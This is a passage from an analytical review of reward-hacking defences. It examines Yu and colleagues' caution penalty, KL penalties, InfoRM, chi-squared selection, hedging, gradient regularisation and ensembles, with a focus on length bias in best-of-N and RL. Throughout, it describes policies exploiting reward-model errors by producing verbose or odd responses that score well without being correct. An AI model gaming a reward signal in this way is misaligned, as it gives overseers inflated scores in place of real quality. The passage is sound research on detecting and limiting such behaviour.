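(1 − λ) · r(x, y) − λ · α(x, y)

so that λ = 0 means the score alone and λ = 1 means the penalty alone. Their appendix also gives two values for the default, 0.2 in the text and 0.8 in the table of settings. The results point to 0.8. The main experiment reached 81.1 per cent on GSM8K at N = 512, and in the experiments on penalty strength a weight of 0.8 gave 81.0 per cent while 0.2 gave only 72.5. At 0.8 the penalty counts four times as much as the reward model's score.

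Suppose a long wrong answer has a score two standard deviations above average and a prediction error one standard deviation above average. Its adjusted score is 0.2 × 2 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.4. A short right answer with a score half a standard deviation below average and an error one standard deviation below average gets 0.2 × (−0.5) − 0.8 × (−1) = 0.7, so it ranks higher. Standardising makes a below-average error negative, so Caution raises the scores of responses that are more typical than average as well as lowering the scores of those that are less typical.

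α does not measure whether the reward model's score is wrong. A response can be unusual because it exploits an error in the reward model or because it is unusually good, and a given prediction error brings the same penalty in either case. Yu and colleagues prove that caution improves on plain best-of-N in a simplified linear setting, but their proof assumes that the reward model errs only in unfamiliar directions.

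They also do not specify whether the prediction error covers every token of a response or only one position. This could matter for length bias, because an error summed over tokens would tend to grow with length, whereas an average would not.

Caution requires little extra compute. It adds one pass through the predictor and one through the first L layers of the reward model, and both can run in parallel with the scoring. An ensemble, the main alternative for estimating uncertainty, requires several reward models.

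### Accuracy with and without the penalty

Yu and colleagues sampled up to 512 responses per question from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta. The reward model was a version of DeBERTa trained by OpenAssistant (OASST), an open-source chatbot project. They counted a selection as successful if its answer was correct. They tested on GSM8K, MATH-500 (a set of harder mathematics problems) and BigBench-Hard (a varied collection of reasoning tasks). They trained the predictor only on GSM8K answers, so the other two benchmarks test whether what it learned about typical answers carries over.

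The table gives accuracy in per cent. "Peak" is the best accuracy at any N from 1 to 512.

| Selection by | GSM8K: peak | at N = 512 | MATH-500: peak | at N = 512 | BigBench-Hard: peak | at N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score alone | 79.3 | 71.5 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3 | 80.3 | 13.6 | 11.9 | 22.9 | 22.1 |
| Score and penalty | 82.6 | 81.1 | 12.3 | 10.1 | 18.5 | 11.0 |

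On GSM8K, the penalty raised peak accuracy by 3.3 percentage points and accuracy at N = 512 by 9.6 points. Yu and colleagues report gains of 4.2 and 15.5 per cent, but these are relative increases, and the second compares the peak with the penalty to the N = 512 result without it. They also describe accuracy with the penalty as rising steadily with N, but their table shows it falling 1.5 points from its peak. This is much less than the 7.7-point fall without the penalty.

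The penalty alone did almost as well on GSM8K as the penalty combined with the reward model, and better on the other two benchmarks. On BigBench-Hard, adding the reward model lowered performance by 11.1 points at N = 512. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the reward model's spurious preferences, which they say dominate on problems far harder than its training data. So in this setting the penalty helped mostly by overriding the reward model's scores, and hardly at all by making better use of them.

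Choosing the most typical response also did better than returning a single sample. The penalty alone reached 22.1 per cent accuracy on BigBench-Hard. Single-sample accuracy can't have been much above 17.3 per cent, the lowest of the three rules' peaks, because all three rules return the same response when N = 1. Something about typical responses made them more likely to be marked correct.

Formatting may be part of the explanation. On GSM8K, the language model was prompted to end with four hash signs followed by the numerical answer. Yu and colleagues remark that on easier problems most responses contain the right answer but not all follow this format, and that the penalty alone at least filters out those that don't. This suggests that their grader marked some right answers wrong because they lacked the hash signs. If so, some of the gain in accuracy is a gain in following the format. The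 collapse on BigBench-Hard also suggests a formatting problem. Many of its questions offer a few fixed options, so random guessing would score far above 1.7 per cent if the grader could read every answer.

Yu and colleagues also tried other ways of softening best-of-N on GSM8K, including chi-squared regularisation, which limits how far selection can shift the distribution of responses. Adding caution to these methods gave results about as stable as caution alone.

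### Which features and which predictor

Yu and colleagues tested whether the reward model's features matter by running the same method with a random target network, as in the original game-playing work. The table gives GSM8K accuracy at N = 512 for different mixing weights.

| Weight on the penalty (λ) | Reward-model features | Random features |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (score alone) | 71.2 | 71.2 |
| 0.2 | 72.5 | 71.3 |
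| 0.4 | 76.0 | 72.1 |
| 0.6 | 80.2 | 73.1 |
| 0.8 | 81.0 | 74.9 |
| 1.0 (penalty alone) | 79.8 | 72.9 |

Random features helped a little at large N, by up to 3.7 points, but lowered the peak at every weight. Yu and colleagues conclude that the penalty needs features that capture something relevant to the task, which fits this result. The successful version of the penalty therefore depends on what the reward model has learned to represent, and reward models represent length, often very clearly. The comparison doesn't show whether the better results came from features for correctness, format or length.

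Accuracy was higher when the penalty used deeper features. On 100 GSM8K problems with 100 responses each, final accuracy was 77 per cent with two layers, 77 with four, 78 with six, 81 with eight and 84 with ten, the deepest setting tested. Each problem counts for one percentage point, so the small steps mean little, but the seven-point rise from two layers to ten is more persuasive. The large version of DeBERTa-v3 has 24 layers, so if that was the reward model, even the deepest setting used features from less than halfway through the network.

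The predictor experiments give some evidence for the old worry that a predictor can copy its target too well. Predictors with the reward model's own architecture had a training error of 0.127, about half that of the simpler ones (0.242 to 0.281). But using them led to slightly fewer correct answers at N = 512 (78.4 to 80.2 per cent, against 81.3 to 82.2 per cent). Yu and colleagues infer that the more faithful predictors also reconstructed the features of unusual responses, which left less error to penalise. They did not test this directly by reporting errors on typical and unusual responses separately. Among the simpler predictors, lower training error was not associated with lower accuracy, so the evidence for this effect comes from one change of architecture.

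A predictor can start from the reward model's embeddings, the vectors that a network assigns to tokens before its first layer, or learn its own. In their notes on the design, Yu and colleagues warn that sharing trainable embeddings "may leak target-specific biases into the predictor". Suppose the reward model's embeddings give special treatment to words that introduce reasoning steps. A predictor with the same embeddings might reproduce the resulting features even in an unfamiliar response, and the penalty would then be too small on exactly the responses that exploit this treatment.

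The default setup nevertheless shared trainable embeddings, which gave the highest accuracy at N = 512, 82.2 per cent against 81.8 for separate embeddings. Separate embeddings had the higher peak, 82.7 per cent against 82.2. These differences are too small to show whether any bias leaked, and no experiment measured bias in the predictor. Separate embeddings would not make the predictor neutral, because it would still learn to reproduce the reward model's hidden states. If those states encode length, a good predictor has to encode it too.

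### A wrong answer that fell from rank 1 to rank 996

The evidence that caution counters verbosity is a case study. In one GSM8K question, Raymond does half as much laundry as Sarah, Sarah does four times as much as David, and Sarah does 400 pounds. Raymond therefore does 200 pounds and David 100, so the difference between them, which is the answer, is 100. One response used four numbered steps but calculated Raymond's amount as half of David's instead of half of Sarah's, and arrived at 50. The reward model ranked this response first among 1,000, but it ranked 996th after the penalty.

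Yu and colleagues compare this with a response to a different question, about rodents in a pet shop. That response was short, correct and in the required format, but the reward model ranked it 976th of 1,000. The penalty moved it up to first. They take the contrast to show that reward models score verbosity as if it were quality, and that caution can help separate correct responses from those that only appear sophisticated.

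The wrong answer also lacked the four hash signs and the final number after them. Yu and colleagues say this omission is probably why its penalty was so large. The two responses also answer different questions and differ in length, format and correctness, and any of these differences could have affected the ranking.

The appendix has two better comparisons, each between a right and a wrong response to the same question. In both, the wrong response has the higher reward. In the first, about a debtor who pays monthly interest of 2 per cent for three months, the wrong response converts the months into years and gets the wrong total. In the second, about a man who counts birds for a week, it counts the two-day totals twice. The wrong responses are longer, at about 105 and 156 words compared with about 71 and 144 for the right ones, by a rough count that includes numbers and symbols. But they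 also lack the marker, which both right responses have. Length and format are therefore confounded in all the published examples.

The laundry answer was not unusually long either, at about 155 words by the same rough count. The ordinary correct GSM8K solutions in *One Bias After Another*, which came from another Llama model, averaged 171 words. If the solutions that trained the predictor were similar in length, the answer's length alone would be a poor explanation for the penalty.

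The missing marker may not be the whole explanation. The laundry answer had the highest reward of the 1,000, so the 995 responses that overtook it must all have had smaller prediction errors. Unless almost all of them included the marker, something else must have made the laundry answer look more unusual than the others that lacked it. Rescoring the same answer with the marker added, and again with the reasoning shortened, would separate the effect of the marker from that of the reasoning's length.

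### The reversed axis in the appendix plots

The appendix also contains scatter plots of reward against "pessimism", which are easy to misread. Under the algorithm, a larger α means a more unusual response and a larger deduction. In the captions, however, Yu and colleagues describe responses with high reward and low pessimism as reward hacking with little support in the typical data, and responses with high pessimism as well-formed answers that caution moves up the ranking.

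The descriptions make sense only if the horizontal axis shows −α, the penalty with its sign reversed, so that points further right are more typical. A reader who takes "pessimism" to mean the size of the penalty will wrongly conclude that the correct answers in the plots receive larger penalties than the wrong ones. The rule that selects by penalty alone must also use −α, since it picks the response with the smallest prediction error.

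Yu and colleagues' commentary on these plots also raises a difficulty for the method. They say the reward model gives low scores to the well-formatted answers because these differ from the style that dominated its training data. Yet under caution, the same answers count as highly typical. Both can be true only if the language model's usual GSM8K answers differ from the reward model's training data, which would make those answers a poor substitute for that data.

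### Length was not measured

Yu and colleagues do not report the length of the responses that any of their rules selected, or how the reward or the penalty varied with length. We therefore cannot tell from accuracy alone how the penalty affected length bias. It might have moved selection towards shorter answers, or it might have replaced long answers that lacked the marker with equally long ones that had it. Accuracy would rise in both cases, but the preference for length would remain in the second.

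The language model could generate at most 500 tokens per response on GSM8K and 1,024 on the other benchmarks. A response cut off at the limit usually has no final answer, so it counts as wrong, and it also lacks the required ending. A reward model that favours length could pick such truncated responses more often as N grows, and the penalty could then remove them because of how they end. That would prevent one harm of length bias without changing how the method ranks two complete answers of different lengths.

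The missing measurement is especially unfortunate because Yu and colleagues probably used reward-model-deberta-v3-large-v2, which *One Bias After Another* found to favour verbose answers. They identify their reward model only as "OASST DeBERTa", a name that could also refer to another of OpenAssistant's DeBERTa reward models. OpenAssistant's documentation for version 2, *Reward model trained from human feedback*, reports that this version is 69.3 per cent accurate on a set of human preferences between dialogues, compared with 55.6 per cent for the earlier large model. Both versions score above 99.8 per cent on a synthetic dataset, but OpenAssistant suspects that some surface pattern there reveals the better answer.

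If the reward model was version 2, its training data looked little like the responses it had to score. The model's page, OpenAssistant's *reward-model-deberta-v3-large-v2* (2023), lists four training datasets: comparisons of summaries, WebGPT's question-answering pairs, synthetic instructions and Anthropic's dialogues. None of them is a collection of arithmetic solutions, and none can include answers from Llama 3.2, which came out later. The longer answer won slightly more often in the WebGPT pairs, so they are one possible source of a preference for length. The caution predictor learned to reproduce the reward model's hidden states on Llama's GSM8K answers. Those states may carry preferences that the reward model learned from its labels, and the predictor's training didn't mark any of them as errors.

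## What do other distribution-based defences hold fixed?

Caution penalises responses whose hidden states are hard to predict. Other defences restrain different quantities, such as the probabilities of tokens, a compressed version of the features, or the strength of selection. Length drift is the change in mean response length that optimisation causes. Whether a defence limits it depends on how far a longer response moves the restrained quantity and how much the longer response raises the reward score. The most direct measurements concern the KL penalty and a reward model called InfoRM.

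### Longer outputs under a KL penalty

The KL penalty compares the probabilities a policy assigns to its responses with those assigned by the fine-tuned model it started from. Singhal and colleagues used this penalty when training Llama-7B models with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), then the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for such training. The runs date from 2023 and used weak reward models, so they are best treated as historical results. The table gives the mean output length in tokens for two values of the penalty coefficient β.

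| Dataset | Before PPO | After PPO, β = 0.04 | After PPO, β = 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 | 230 | 120 |
| Technical questions | 203 | 257 | 250 |
| RLCD | 59 | 94 | 97 |

Outputs grew longer on every dataset. Generation stopped at about 256 tokens, and the technical answers had nearly reached that limit, so they might have grown further without it.

Tripling the penalty removed most of the growth in output length on WebGPT, but it also cut the gain in reward from 0.82 to 0.20 points. On RLCD, it did not shorten the outputs. Even larger penalties interfered with training.

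Singhal and colleagues measured how much of the reward gain came from length by sorting outputs into bands of 20 tokens and comparing rewards before and after training within each band. With the standard penalty, improvement within bands made up 2 per cent of the gain on WebGPT, 27 per cent on RLCD and 53 per cent on the technical questions. The WebGPT figure rests on few comparisons, because the lengths before and after training hardly overlapped. With the stronger penalty they overlapped more, but the share was still only 15 per cent. On RLCD the stronger penalty lowered the share to 19 per cent, so length accounted for a larger share of the gain.

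A shift towards longer answers can be cheap in KL terms. Suppose a model gives short answers 80 per cent of the time and long ones 20 per cent, and training reverses these proportions without changing how the model writes either kind. The divergence is

0.8 · log(0.8/0.2) + 0.2 · log(0.2/0.8) ≈ 0.83

With β = 0.04 this costs 0.03 points. The reversal is worthwhile if long answers score just 0.06 points higher than short ones.

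The KL penalty did restrain length when Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. Without the penalty, outputs overshot the targets, reaching 167 tokens on WebGPT (target 156) and 163 on RLCD (target 120). With it, they reached 118 and 98. A panel of AI judges preferred the penalised policy's outputs to the starting model's 56 per cent of the time on WebGPT and 64 per cent on RLCD, about as often as after ordinary PPO. Without the penalty, the rates were 53 and 51 per cent. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty discourages repetitive text, which pushes the policy to gain length by adding description instead. On that reading, the penalty protects fluency but allows length to grow as long as the text stays fluent.

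The reward model determined which way output length drifted. Outputs did not get longer when Singhal and colleagues trained with a harmlessness reward model, whose scores fell slightly with length. On the technical questions, training with a reward model fitted to length-balanced pairs shortened outputs from 203 tokens to 148.

### What the information bottleneck filters out

Miao and colleagues change the reward model as well as the penalty. Their reward model, InfoRM, applies the information bottleneck, a method for learning a compressed representation that keeps only what helps to predict some target. If X is the pair of responses, Y the label and S the compressed representation, the aim is to maximise

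I(S; Y) − β · I(X; S | Y)

I(S; Y) is the mutual information between S and Y, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The second term measures how much S reveals about the responses beyond what the label reveals. The coefficient β sets how heavily the objective penalises that extra information and is unrelated to the KL coefficient above.

Neither quantity is easy to compute, so training uses a substitute:

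1. The language model's hidden state goes through a layer that outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each of 128 or 256 numbers.
2. The model draws those numbers at random from the corresponding normal distributions. The result, s, is the compressed representation.
3. A small network g turns s into a score.
4. Training minimises the usual Bradley-Terry loss plus β times the KL divergence between each response's distribution over s and a standard normal distribution.

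A representation that matches the standard normal distribution for every response carries no information, so the added term penalises information. Because Miao and colleagues replace the conditional term with a simpler upper bound, the penalty applies to all information about the responses. The representation keeps a feature if it improves the prediction of the labels by enough to offset the penalty.

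Miao and colleagues say that this filters out information irrelevant to human preference, with length as their main example. They argue that people can care about detail but not about length itself. But InfoRM, like any reward model, learns only from the labels. If the labels favour length more than content justifies, length helps predict them, so training encourages the bottleneck to keep it.

In the simplest mathematical case, where the features and a single numerical label are all normally distributed, the best bottleneck keeps just one direction, the one ordinary linear regression would find. Suppose regression on the labels gives correctness a weight of 2 and length a weight of 3, as in the example of the sum. The bottleneck adds noise to the combined score but keeps the ratio at 2 to 3. It discards features that don't help predict the label. A real InfoRM is not linear, so the ratio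 could change, but nothing in the objective favours correctness over length.

The benchmark results fit this account. On held-out pairs from the two Anthropic datasets that supplied its training data, InfoRM was about as accurate as a standard reward model. With Llama2-7B as the base model, InfoRM scored 73.7 per cent on the helpfulness pairs and the standard model scored 73.6. If length had been an important cue for these labels and the bottleneck had removed it, accuracy should have dropped, as it did when Singhal and colleagues balanced their data. On unfamiliar data, InfoRM beat the standard model by 1.2 to 3.8 points on RewardBench across four base models, but by only 0.4 to 1.2 points on RM-Bench, which tests whether reward models can detect subtle differences in content regardless of style. The bottleneck may therefore help mostly by discarding patterns peculiar to the training set.

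Miao and colleagues also plotted the mean length of responses during reinforcement learning for Llama2-7B, using AlpacaFarm prompts and Anthropic's helpfulness prompts. Policies trained against InfoRM wrote substantially shorter responses than policies trained against a standard reward model. This is evidence of less length drift, but the cause could be either that InfoRM gives length less weight or that it prevents the repetitive text policies produce when they exploit a reward model heavily. Scoring the same content at two lengths with both reward models would distinguish these explanations.

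### A penalty on distance in the compressed space

The second part of Miao and colleagues' method is a penalty called IBL (information bottleneck latent regularisation). They collect responses from the fine-tuned model, compute s for each, and record the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much the numbers vary and how they vary together. The penalty on a new response is its Mahalanobis distance from that collection:

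D(s) = √((s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ))

In one dimension, the distance D is the number of standard deviations between the response and the mean. In several dimensions, it also accounts for correlations between them. Reinforcement learning then maximises r − γ · D, where γ sets the strength of the penalty. Miao and colleagues recommend a γ of 0.1.

The distance is scaled by the natural spread, so a given change is penalised less along a direction in which ordinary responses already vary widely. Length is probably one such direction, if the bottleneck retains it. The penalty also treats unusually short and unusually long responses alike, so its effect on mean length depends on how long the fine-tuned model's responses were. In the plots described above, adding IBL to InfoRM shortened responses further, which is consistent with the penalty pulling them towards a shorter reference.

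The penalty uses the distance rather than its square, which makes a large difference when there are many dimensions. Suppose the fine-tuned model's responses are roughly normally distributed in 128 dimensions. A typical response then has a squared distance of about 128 and a distance of 11.3. If training moves it three standard deviations along one direction, such as length, the squared distance rises to about 137 and the distance to 11.7. With γ = 0.1, this adds only 0.04 points to the penalty, whereas a penalty on the squared distance with the same γ would rise by 0.9 points. IBL should therefore respond strongly to failures that disturb many features at once, but only weakly to a moderate shift in one.

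Miao and colleagues do show that gross failures are outliers. Across four language models and 15 datasets, the responses that GPT-4 marked as hacked lay much further from the fine-tuned model's responses than the unmarked ones did. GPT-4's instructions listed three signs of hacking: severe repetition, refusing harmless requests out of excessive caution, and wandering off the topic. An answer that stays on topic and pads each point with an extra sentence shows none of these signs, so the experiment did not test whether such answers are outliers.

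The Mahalanobis Outlier Probability (MOP) uses the same distance as a warning signal during training. If the fine-tuned model's responses are normally distributed, their squared distances follow a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are dimensions. That gives each new response a p-value, the chance that an ordinary response would lie at least as far out. MOP is the share of responses with a p-value below a threshold such as 0.01. With a standard reward model, it stayed low early in training and then rose sharply as outliers appeared. Stopping training at that warning gave better results than a KL penalty. MOP stayed low under IBL, but this is weaker evidence because IBL penalises nearly the same quantity.

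MOP could miss a length shift for the same reason as IBL. If the test ran directly on 128 normally distributed dimensions, moving every response three standard deviations along one of them would raise MOP only from 1 per cent to about 4 per cent. Miao and colleagues first apply a mapping meant to make outliers stand out, which might increase the test's sensitivity.

GPT-4 compared the overall quality of responses from differently trained versions of Llama2-7B. Each cell below gives the percentages of wins, ties and losses for the first method named.

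| Comparison | Helpfulness prompts | Harmlessness prompts |
|---|---|---|
| InfoRM against standard reward model | 58.5 / 27.6 / 13.9 | 63.6 / 28.8 / 7.6 |
| InfoRM against standard reward model with KL penalty | 64.4 / 25.7 / 9.9 | 34.9 / 36.7 / 28.4 |
| InfoRM with IBL against InfoRM alone | 28.2 / 47.6 / 24.2 | 39.2 / 44.5 / 16.3 |
| InfoRM with IBL against InfoRM with KL penalty | 57.0 / 30.0 / 13.0 | 30.0 / 45.8 / 24.2 |

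Most of the improvement on helpfulness prompts came from the reward model, since adding IBL made little difference there. GPT-4's bias toward longer responses is unlikely to explain the improvement, because InfoRM's responses to these prompts were shorter.

Miao and colleagues justify IBL as a form of pessimism, which means optimising the lowest plausible reward given the data. Assuming a linear reward model, they show that this worst case equals the estimated reward minus a multiple of the Mahalanobis distance. The uncertainty in their proof comes from estimating the weights from a limited number of labels. If the labellers favoured length, the weights being estimated include that preference, and more data would only make the estimate more certain. The proof also assumes that the fine-tuned model wrote the responses in the preference data, but in the experiments the fine-tuning data came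 from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations, and the preference pairs came from Anthropic.

They add that both tools apply only in InfoRM's compressed space. In a standard reward model's features, outliers were more scattered and did not reliably coincide with hacking. This is a reason to be cautious about any penalty on such features, although Yu and colleagues measure unusualness by prediction error instead of distance from a mean.

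### Selection with a chi-squared penalty

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, replace best-of-N with a gentler selection rule called InferenceTimePessimism. It needs only the score and a supply of samples from the language model π₀, and does not look at features. The rule approximates the policy that maximises the expected score minus β times the chi-squared divergence,

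χ²(π ‖ π₀) = ½ · E[(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x) − 1)²]

where the average runs over responses from π₀. The solution is

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · max(0, (r(x, y) − c)/β)

with the constant c chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. In practice the algorithm draws N responses, uses their scores to estimate c, and then accepts or rejects responses at random so that each has roughly the right probability.

Under a chi-squared penalty, a response's probability grows in proportion to its score above c, whereas under a KL penalty it grows exponentially with the score. Suppose nearly all responses score close to zero and a very rare one scores 5 by mistake. With β = 0.5, the KL-regularised policy makes the rare response about 22,000 times as probable as it was under π₀, while the chi-squared policy makes it only about 11 times as probable.

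That protects against rare errors, but length bias on ordinary responses is a common error. If π₀ produces the three answers to "17 + 26" equally often, and the scores are 2 for the short right answer, 5 for the long right one and 3 for the long wrong one, then setting β = 2 makes their probabilities 11, 61 and 28 per cent. The long wrong answer is two and a half times as probable as the short right one. Raising β to 10 gives 29, 39 and 32 per cent, which weakens the preference for the long wrong answer but does not reverse it. No value of β would reverse it, because the rule changes how strongly selection follows the score, not the score itself.

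Huang and colleagues prove a limit on how far the rule can fall short of a comparison policy. Up to a constant factor, the shortfall in true reward is at most

√(C · ε²) + β · C + ε²/β

Here ε² is the reward model's mean squared error on responses from π₀, and C measures how heavily the comparison policy concentrates on responses that π₀ seldom produces. Once N is large enough, the limit doesn't depend on N, whereas the corresponding limit for best-of-N contains a term √(N · ε²) that grows with N. Huang and colleagues also construct cases in which best-of-N actually deteriorates at about that rate.

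The guarantee is a lower bound on quality, though it is often summarised as quality not falling with N. If the rule's quality starts above the bound, it can still decline as N grows, but not below the bound.

The height of the floor depends on ε², which includes any in-distribution length bias. If each standard deviation of length adds b points of undeserved score, and this error is independent of the others, it adds b² to the mean squared error. In the example of the sum, the true rewards are 2, 2 and 0, so the errors are 0, 3 and 3 and their mean square is 6. The theorem only covers mean squared errors up to 1, so it offers no protection here, even though all three responses are typical.

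In the experiments, the chi-squared rule helped most with the weakest reward model. On GSM8K, with 8,192 samples from the small language model Phi-3-Mini, best-of-N with a 1.4-billion-parameter OpenAssistant reward model lowered accuracy by 5.6 per cent relative to a single sample, while the chi-squared rule, with the best β, raised it by 0.9 per cent. With ArmoRM, a stronger reward model, best-of-N did slightly better than the chi-squared rule (13.1 per cent against 12.4), and its advantage was much larger when the samples came from Mistral-7B (63.7 per cent against 53.2). These comparisons count correct answers and do not measure the effect on length.

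### Tuning the amount of selection

A developer who has some true rewards can also measure how much selection is safe. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, call this hedging. They apply it to three rules:

- Best-of-N, where the setting to tune is N.
- Soft best-of-N, which picks among N responses at random with probabilities that grow exponentially with the score. The setting is how fast they grow.
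- Best-of-Poisson, which draws the number of samples from a Poisson distribution. The setting is that distribution's mean.

The HedgeTune paper proves that, for best-of-N and best-of-Poisson, the expected true reward either moves in one direction as the method's parameter increases or has a single turning point. The HedgeTune algorithm converts scores to percentiles and finds the parameter value at which the true reward stops rising. It needs a one-time calibration on responses that have both reward-model and true-reward scores.

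A synthetic test used a reward model whose ranking was wrong only among the top 5 per cent of 60,000 responses. With about 50 or more samples, well-tuned soft selection still achieved about 10 per cent more true reward than best-of-N. A second test followed Gao and colleagues' method, with a reward model called AlpacaRM as the gold standard and a quarter of the labels deliberately corrupted. Tuning again found the peak in the gold score.

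Hedging does not change how the reward model ranks responses. If length bias lowers the true reward at high N, HedgeTune will choose a lower setting, which weakens the useful selection for content as well as the selection for length. The calibration depends on the true rewards scoring length correctly. In the second test, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments, any length bias in the gold model would count as quality. The main experiments report true-reward scores but not response lengths.

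### Avoiding sharp peaks in the score

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, do without a reference distribution. They argue that reward hacking often means finding a sharp peak, where a small change in the response causes a large change in score. If the true reward varies smoothly, such a peak must be an error. Their objective is

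E[r(x, y)] − γ · ‖∇J‖²

where J is the expected score and ∇J is its gradient with respect to the policy's weights. The penalty steers training towards flat regions, where small changes in the weights barely affect the score.

In one run, a small Qwen model learned arithmetic from a larger one's judgments. The gradient grew just as the true reward collapsed, and penalising the gradient prevented the collapse. Ackermann and colleagues also report that, when training on human preferences, the gradient penalty gave higher win rates than a KL penalty. Their proof assumes continuous actions, whereas text is discrete, and they acknowledge that it does not exclude convergence to "flat but incorrect regions".

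A length bias could easily produce such a region. If each extra sentence adds a small, steady amount to the score, there is no sharp peak to avoid. Once responses reach the generation limit, they can't gain more from length, so the gradient from length disappears. This argument is based on the form of the penalty, and measuring response length during training would test it.

In the same work, Ackermann and colleagues examine Reference Resets, which periodically replace the KL penalty's reference model with a more recent version of the policy. They find that resets lead to flatter regions in which the reward model is more accurate. Each reset also moves the baseline from which the penalty measures change. If the policy has already become wordier by then, the new reference includes the extra length, and further training can add more without a larger penalty than before.

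### Reward models that agree on the same mistake

An ensemble scores each response with several reward models and treats their disagreement as a sign of error. Miao and colleagues compare InfoRM with three versions that use the average score, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. InfoRM beat all three in GPT-4's judgement, though by a smaller margin than it beat a single standard reward model. On the helpfulness prompts with Llama2-7B, for example, it won 49.2 per cent of comparisons with the averaging ensemble and lost 15.3 per cent.

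Disagreement among the reward models in an ensemble cannot reveal an error they all share. Suppose three models score a short correct answer 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1, and a long correct answer 4.9, 5.0 and 5.1. They disagree equally about both answers, so any penalty for disagreement cancels out when the answers are compared. The long answer leads by 3 points whether the ensemble uses the average, the lowest score or the average minus the penalty.

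Ensemble members trained on the same preference pairs are likely to share any length bias in the labels. Using different base models might expose preferences inherited from pretraining, since Christian and colleagues found that these differ between model families. It would not expose a preference that all members learned from the labels.

The table sets out what each defence restrains and what it leaves free.

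| Defence | Space | Reference distribution | What can still move | Evidence on length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | Probabilities of responses | Fine-tuned model | Length, if the text stays fluent | Outputs grew on all three datasets of Singhal and colleagues |
| InfoRM | Compressed features | None | Any feature that predicts the labels | Shorter outputs than with a standard reward model, for one language model on two prompt sets |
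| IBL | Compressed features | Fine-tuned model's responses | Moderate shifts along a few directions | Shorter outputs than with InfoRM alone, in the same runs |
| Chi-squared selection | Probabilities of responses | Model that supplies the samples | Choice among typical responses, including by length | Main experiments measure accuracy |
| Hedging | Percentiles of the score | Model that supplies the samples | Every preference in the score, at reduced strength | Main experiments measure true reward |
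| Gradient regularisation | Policy weights | None | Features that raise the score gradually | Headline results are win rates and correctness |
| Ensembles | Scores of several reward models | None | Errors that all members share | Miao and colleagues compare ensembles by win rate |

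## When does a bias survive the penalty, and when is it removed?

A typicality penalty can remove a length bias that appears only on responses unlike the reference distribution. If the bias is already present among typical responses, the penalty leaves it in place, and best-of-N may increase length more than it would without the penalty. Both results follow from a simple model that Yu and colleagues built to explain why caution works, if we relax one of its assumptions.

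### What the caution theorem proves

In the model, each response to a fixed prompt is a vector y of d features, and the language model's responses follow a normal distribution with mean zero. The true reward and the learned reward are both linear:

r*(y) = θ* · y and r̂(y) = θ̂ · y

Yu and colleagues model typical responses as a subspace V with far fewer than d dimensions. They assume that the learned and true rewards agree on every response in V and that the true reward depends only on directions in V. The learned weights are therefore θ̂ = θ* + e, where the error e is orthogonal to V.

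The argument has four steps.

1. Selecting with the true reward would gain σ · M on average, where σ is the standard deviation of the true reward and M is the expected maximum of N standard normal draws. M is about 3.04 for N = 512 and grows roughly like √(2 log N), so the attainable reward has no upper limit.
2. Plain best-of-N gains only a fixed share of this, 1/√(1 + ρ²), where ρ is the standard deviation of the error divided by σ. If the two are equal, the share is 71 per cent for every N.
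3. Now subtract λ times the distance from V. The error can add at most ‖e‖ points per unit of distance, so if λ is at least ‖e‖, the adjusted score never exceeds the true reward. The shortfall from the best attainable reward is then at most about λ · √T, where T is the total variance of the responses outside V. This limit does not depend on N, so as N grows the shortfall becomes a vanishing share of the attainable reward.
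4. Prediction error can stand in for the distance. Suppose a predictor starts from random weights and trains only on responses in V. Gradient descent then never changes its weights in the other directions, where they still differ from the target's. With enough hidden units, the resulting error is close to the distance from V. Yu and colleagues prove this for a linear network and, up to constant factors, for a simple network with one hidden layer.

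The fourth step differs from the experiments, where Yu and colleagues trained the predictor on the language model's own samples. In the theorem these samples spread outside V, since otherwise best-of-N would have no errors to exploit. If the samples cover every direction, a linear predictor trained on them until it converges matches the target everywhere, and the penalty is zero. The practical method must therefore depend on something the linear proof leaves out, such as limited training or capacity. The proof also uses a random target network, which did poorly in the experiments.

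The proof also implicitly assumes that the parts of a response inside and outside V are independent, which is not true for every normal distribution. If good answers tended to be odd, a penalty on oddity would reduce quality more than the theorem allows.

### Where the theorem rules out length bias

In the theorem, V is both the region where the reward model is right and the region that the predictor's training data cover, but these regions can differ. If typical responses vary in length and the reward model gives undeserved points for length, its scores are wrong inside V. Excluding variation in length from V would remove this error, but then the predictor's training responses could not vary in length at all. The theorem therefore excludes in-distribution bias by assumption. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this restriction, describing it as limiting the error to out-of-distribution effects.

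Huang and colleagues make a weaker assumption, since their error measure ε² includes any length bias on typical responses. The best possible guarantee is then worse. For any selection method that uses only samples, their probabilities and their scores, there is a case in which it falls short of a comparison policy by at least

¼ · √(C · ε²)

where C is again the comparison policy's concentration on rare responses. More samples do not help. Yu and colleagues obtain a vanishing relative shortfall because they assume more about where the errors are.

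*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) adds that optimisation can exploit errors near the starting distribution by concentrating probability there.

### Removing an oddity can increase length drift

The following calculation relaxes the agreement assumption and does not appear in Yu and colleagues' paper. Suppose that responses to a prompt have three independent features, each a standard normal variable: quality Q, length L and an oddity O, which stands for whatever lies outside V. The rewards are

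true reward = Q

learned reward = Q + 1 · L + 2 · O

The calculation needs only Gao and colleagues' rule for a score made of true reward plus independent noise, which divides selection among the components in proportion to their variances. Best-of-N moves each feature by M times its weight, divided by the square root of the sum of squared weights. Here M is 3.04 and the squared weights sum to 6, so quality rises by 3.04/√6 = 1.24 standard deviations. The table gives the average result for N = 512.

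| Part of the score that an ideal penalty cancels | Quality | Length | Oddity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain best-of-N) | 1.24 | 1.24 | 2.48 |
| Oddity | 2.15 | 2.15 | 0 |
| Oddity and length | 3.04 | 0 | 0 |

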